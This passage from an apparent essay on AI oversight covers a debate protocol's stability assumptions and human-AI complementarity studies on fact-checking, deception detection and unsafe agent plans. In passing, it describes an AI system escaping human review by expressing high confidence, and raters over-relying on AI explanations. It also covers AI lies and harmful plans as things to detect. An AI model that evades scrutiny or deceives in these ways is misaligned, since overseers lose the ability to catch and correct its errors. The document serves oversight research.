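Suppose the coding agent acts as prover and claims that its patch works. It divides the claim into four subclaims, one for each part of the code. Exactly one part is broken, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 75% while giving zero probability to all four being true. If the prover challenges one of the 75% estimates as too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so its average gain is zero. Under the older rules, an opponent who had to identify the broken part would succeed one time in four. If this happened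 at five levels in a row, the opponent would succeed about one time in a thousand.

If all four parts worked and the estimator still gave 75%, an honest prover who knew this could claim that the estimate was too low and gain 0.25 every time.

The estimator's probabilities can be far from the truth as long as the prover can't predict how they are wrong. This is also Arbital's requirement for an overseer scoring an agent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can meet this requirement, to any chosen accuracy, with a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's. That extra computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so the prover has to divide each question into only a few subclaims.

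An honest prover wins only under the further assumptions that it knows the right answer to every subclaim it uses and that its argument is stable, meaning that slight doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a serious doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

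For example, suppose we want to know whether most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4, and a 1% doubt about each study creates at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. By contrast, suppose a proof has 100 steps that must all be correct. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, a 1% doubt about each step means the proof certainly fails. A dishonest estimator could therefore reject a correct proof by expressing a small doubt about each step, and the prover could win very little by showing that any one doubt was unjustified.

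The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, because it can't distinguish the two. This makes it safer but less useful, and means that obfuscated arguments still limit what a debate can establish. A prover may know that its code works but have no stable way to show it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover could add more tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any single one. They also suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

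Their main theorem is about rewards rather than individual verdicts. If the assumptions nearly always hold and training reaches an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then responds to it, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is now a small tolerance chosen in advance. The theorem also assumes that the human's final judgments are correct, so it gives no protection against systematic human mistakes. Three researchers found and corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability, then became co-authors. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but experiments will have to show whether training can produce one.

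### Fact-checking with AI help

Experiments on debate have so far given mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) summarises the earlier ones, including two from 2024 led by Akbir Khan and Zachary Kenton. Debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, such as a text only the debaters could read. It helped little when judges and debaters had the same information, and extra rounds didn't help.

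In their own Google DeepMind study, they tested what kind of AI help makes human verdicts more reliable. Raters recruited online judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from answers Google's Gemini had given to real users, and the researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct.

They also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict, and was fairly well calibrated.

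The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of the human raters was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the AI's 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

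This division of labour prevents people from correcting errors the AI makes confidently. The AI made about 236 errors in total, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 were in sentences where the AI was confident, which people did not review. An AI system could therefore avoid scrutiny just by expressing high confidence.

Next, the researchers gave nine groups of raters different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences, while a tenth group worked alone. The table compares three of these groups. The 45% figure and the last two columns follow from the published results.

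| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy | Accuracy when agreeing with the AI | Accuracy when disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 74% | 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 77% | 67% |
| The same, plus the AI's explanation and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% | 71% | 68% |

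Showing raters the sources made their verdicts more reliable both when they agreed with the AI and when they disagreed. It was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy.

Adding the AI's explanation and verdict led raters to over-rely on the AI, so that when it was wrong they did worse with help than without it. These raters agreed with the AI 74% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw only the sources. Their agreement was also weaker evidence that the AI was right. The AI's verdict was correct 71% of the time when a rater who had read its explanation agreed, compared with 74% when the rater had seen nothing from the AI. An overseer who treats agreement from a rater who has read the explanation as independent confirmation is partly counting the AI's opinion twice.

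Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence, without any explanation, also relied on it too much. Those who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance. The AI's confidence was useful for deciding which sentences people should check, but showing it to the people checking them didn't help.

One group of raters saw a simple debate, in which the AI argued both that the sentence was accurate and that it wasn't. They didn't rely on the AI too much, but they were right only 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than raters with no help, though this difference could also have been due to chance. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and the raters had twice as much to read as any other group, so many may have ignored the debate. The result is weak evidence about debates in which trained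 opponents narrow a dispute to one checkable point.

Paying raters a bonus for accuracy made little difference. The researchers offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were correct, but those who saw the AI's explanation and verdict still relied too much on the AI.

The best result came from a later group that saw only sources. Combining their majority verdicts on the 280 sentences with the AI's verdicts on the rest raised accuracy to 91.3%. But some of those raters had taken part before, and raters improved with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1%. By then, sources no longer gave a significant benefit, and raters shown the full explanation with a verdict and a confidence figure were significantly less accurate than raters with no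 help. A company that measured an AI assistant's value only once, with new staff, could therefore be wrong about its value a few months later.

### Harder tasks and confident mistakes

Fact-checking suited this approach because the AI's confidence was informative and the sources were easy to separate from its opinion. Two follow-up studies in 2026, which share a lead researcher with the first, covered a wider range of tasks.

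*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about science, long documents, facts and deception. In the main comparison, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Dividing the questions between the AI and the humans according to confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence was little help in identifying them. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

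Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to questions where it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But about two thirds of the improvement came from the minority of questions that the AI got right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on those questions and by 5.3 points on the ones the AI got wrong, and the smaller rise could have been chance.

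In another version, the AI broke each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure about. This is a modest version of the decomposition that iterated amplification relies on. Decomposition helped with questions that divide into independent parts, but not with detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which another AI system might be behaving suspiciously, the assisting AI produced sub-questions about gardening. None of them were about the system's behavior, so good answers to all of them couldn't settle the original question.

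*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest of these studies. It covers 35,613 judgments by 416 people on 3,957 items, which included harmful plans by AI agents, lies by AI systems and biased answers. This time people and AI were about equally accurate. The majority verdict of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

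AI help reduced this potential. One group saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. The table shows the results per 1,000 items.

| | Unaided people | People shown Sonnet's three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong, people right | 127 | 71 |
| Sonnet wrong, people wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Sonnet right, people wrong | 155 | 108 |
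| People's overall accuracy | 62.5% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors. A second method, in which Google's Gemini divided up the task and filled in the parts it was confident about, raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but people's accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have recommended this assistant, even though it made people worse at correcting the AI's errors, which is the main purpose of an overseer.

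The effect also appeared where mistakes could be dangerous. Unaided people correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set of tasks. With the two kinds of help, they judged 81.2% and 84.9% correctly. (The researchers caution that they compared groups without establishing that the help caused the differences.)

A different design might have given the people in this study more chance to correct the AI. On one set of deception tasks, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of the three was right, participants who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time. On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the sub-answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

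Shi, Christ and colleagues then tried to decide after the fact whether to believe the people or the AI. They tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measure and method. Even the best method for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always believing whichever side was more accurate overall.

Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was a bigger problem than calibration. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for the level of agreement among the human raters. Rescaling the confidence figures improved their overall calibration but didn't reliably make them better at identifying errors.

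All three studies used people recruited online, so specialists might correct more of an AI system's mistakes. The results also depend on how the judge receives the AI's help. Shi, Christ and colleagues recommend trying assistants that supply evidence without a verdict, as in the fact-checking study, and asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. They want researchers to test both ideas on answers where the AI is confident and wrong, because a system that uses the AI's confidence to decide which answers people review may never show them those.
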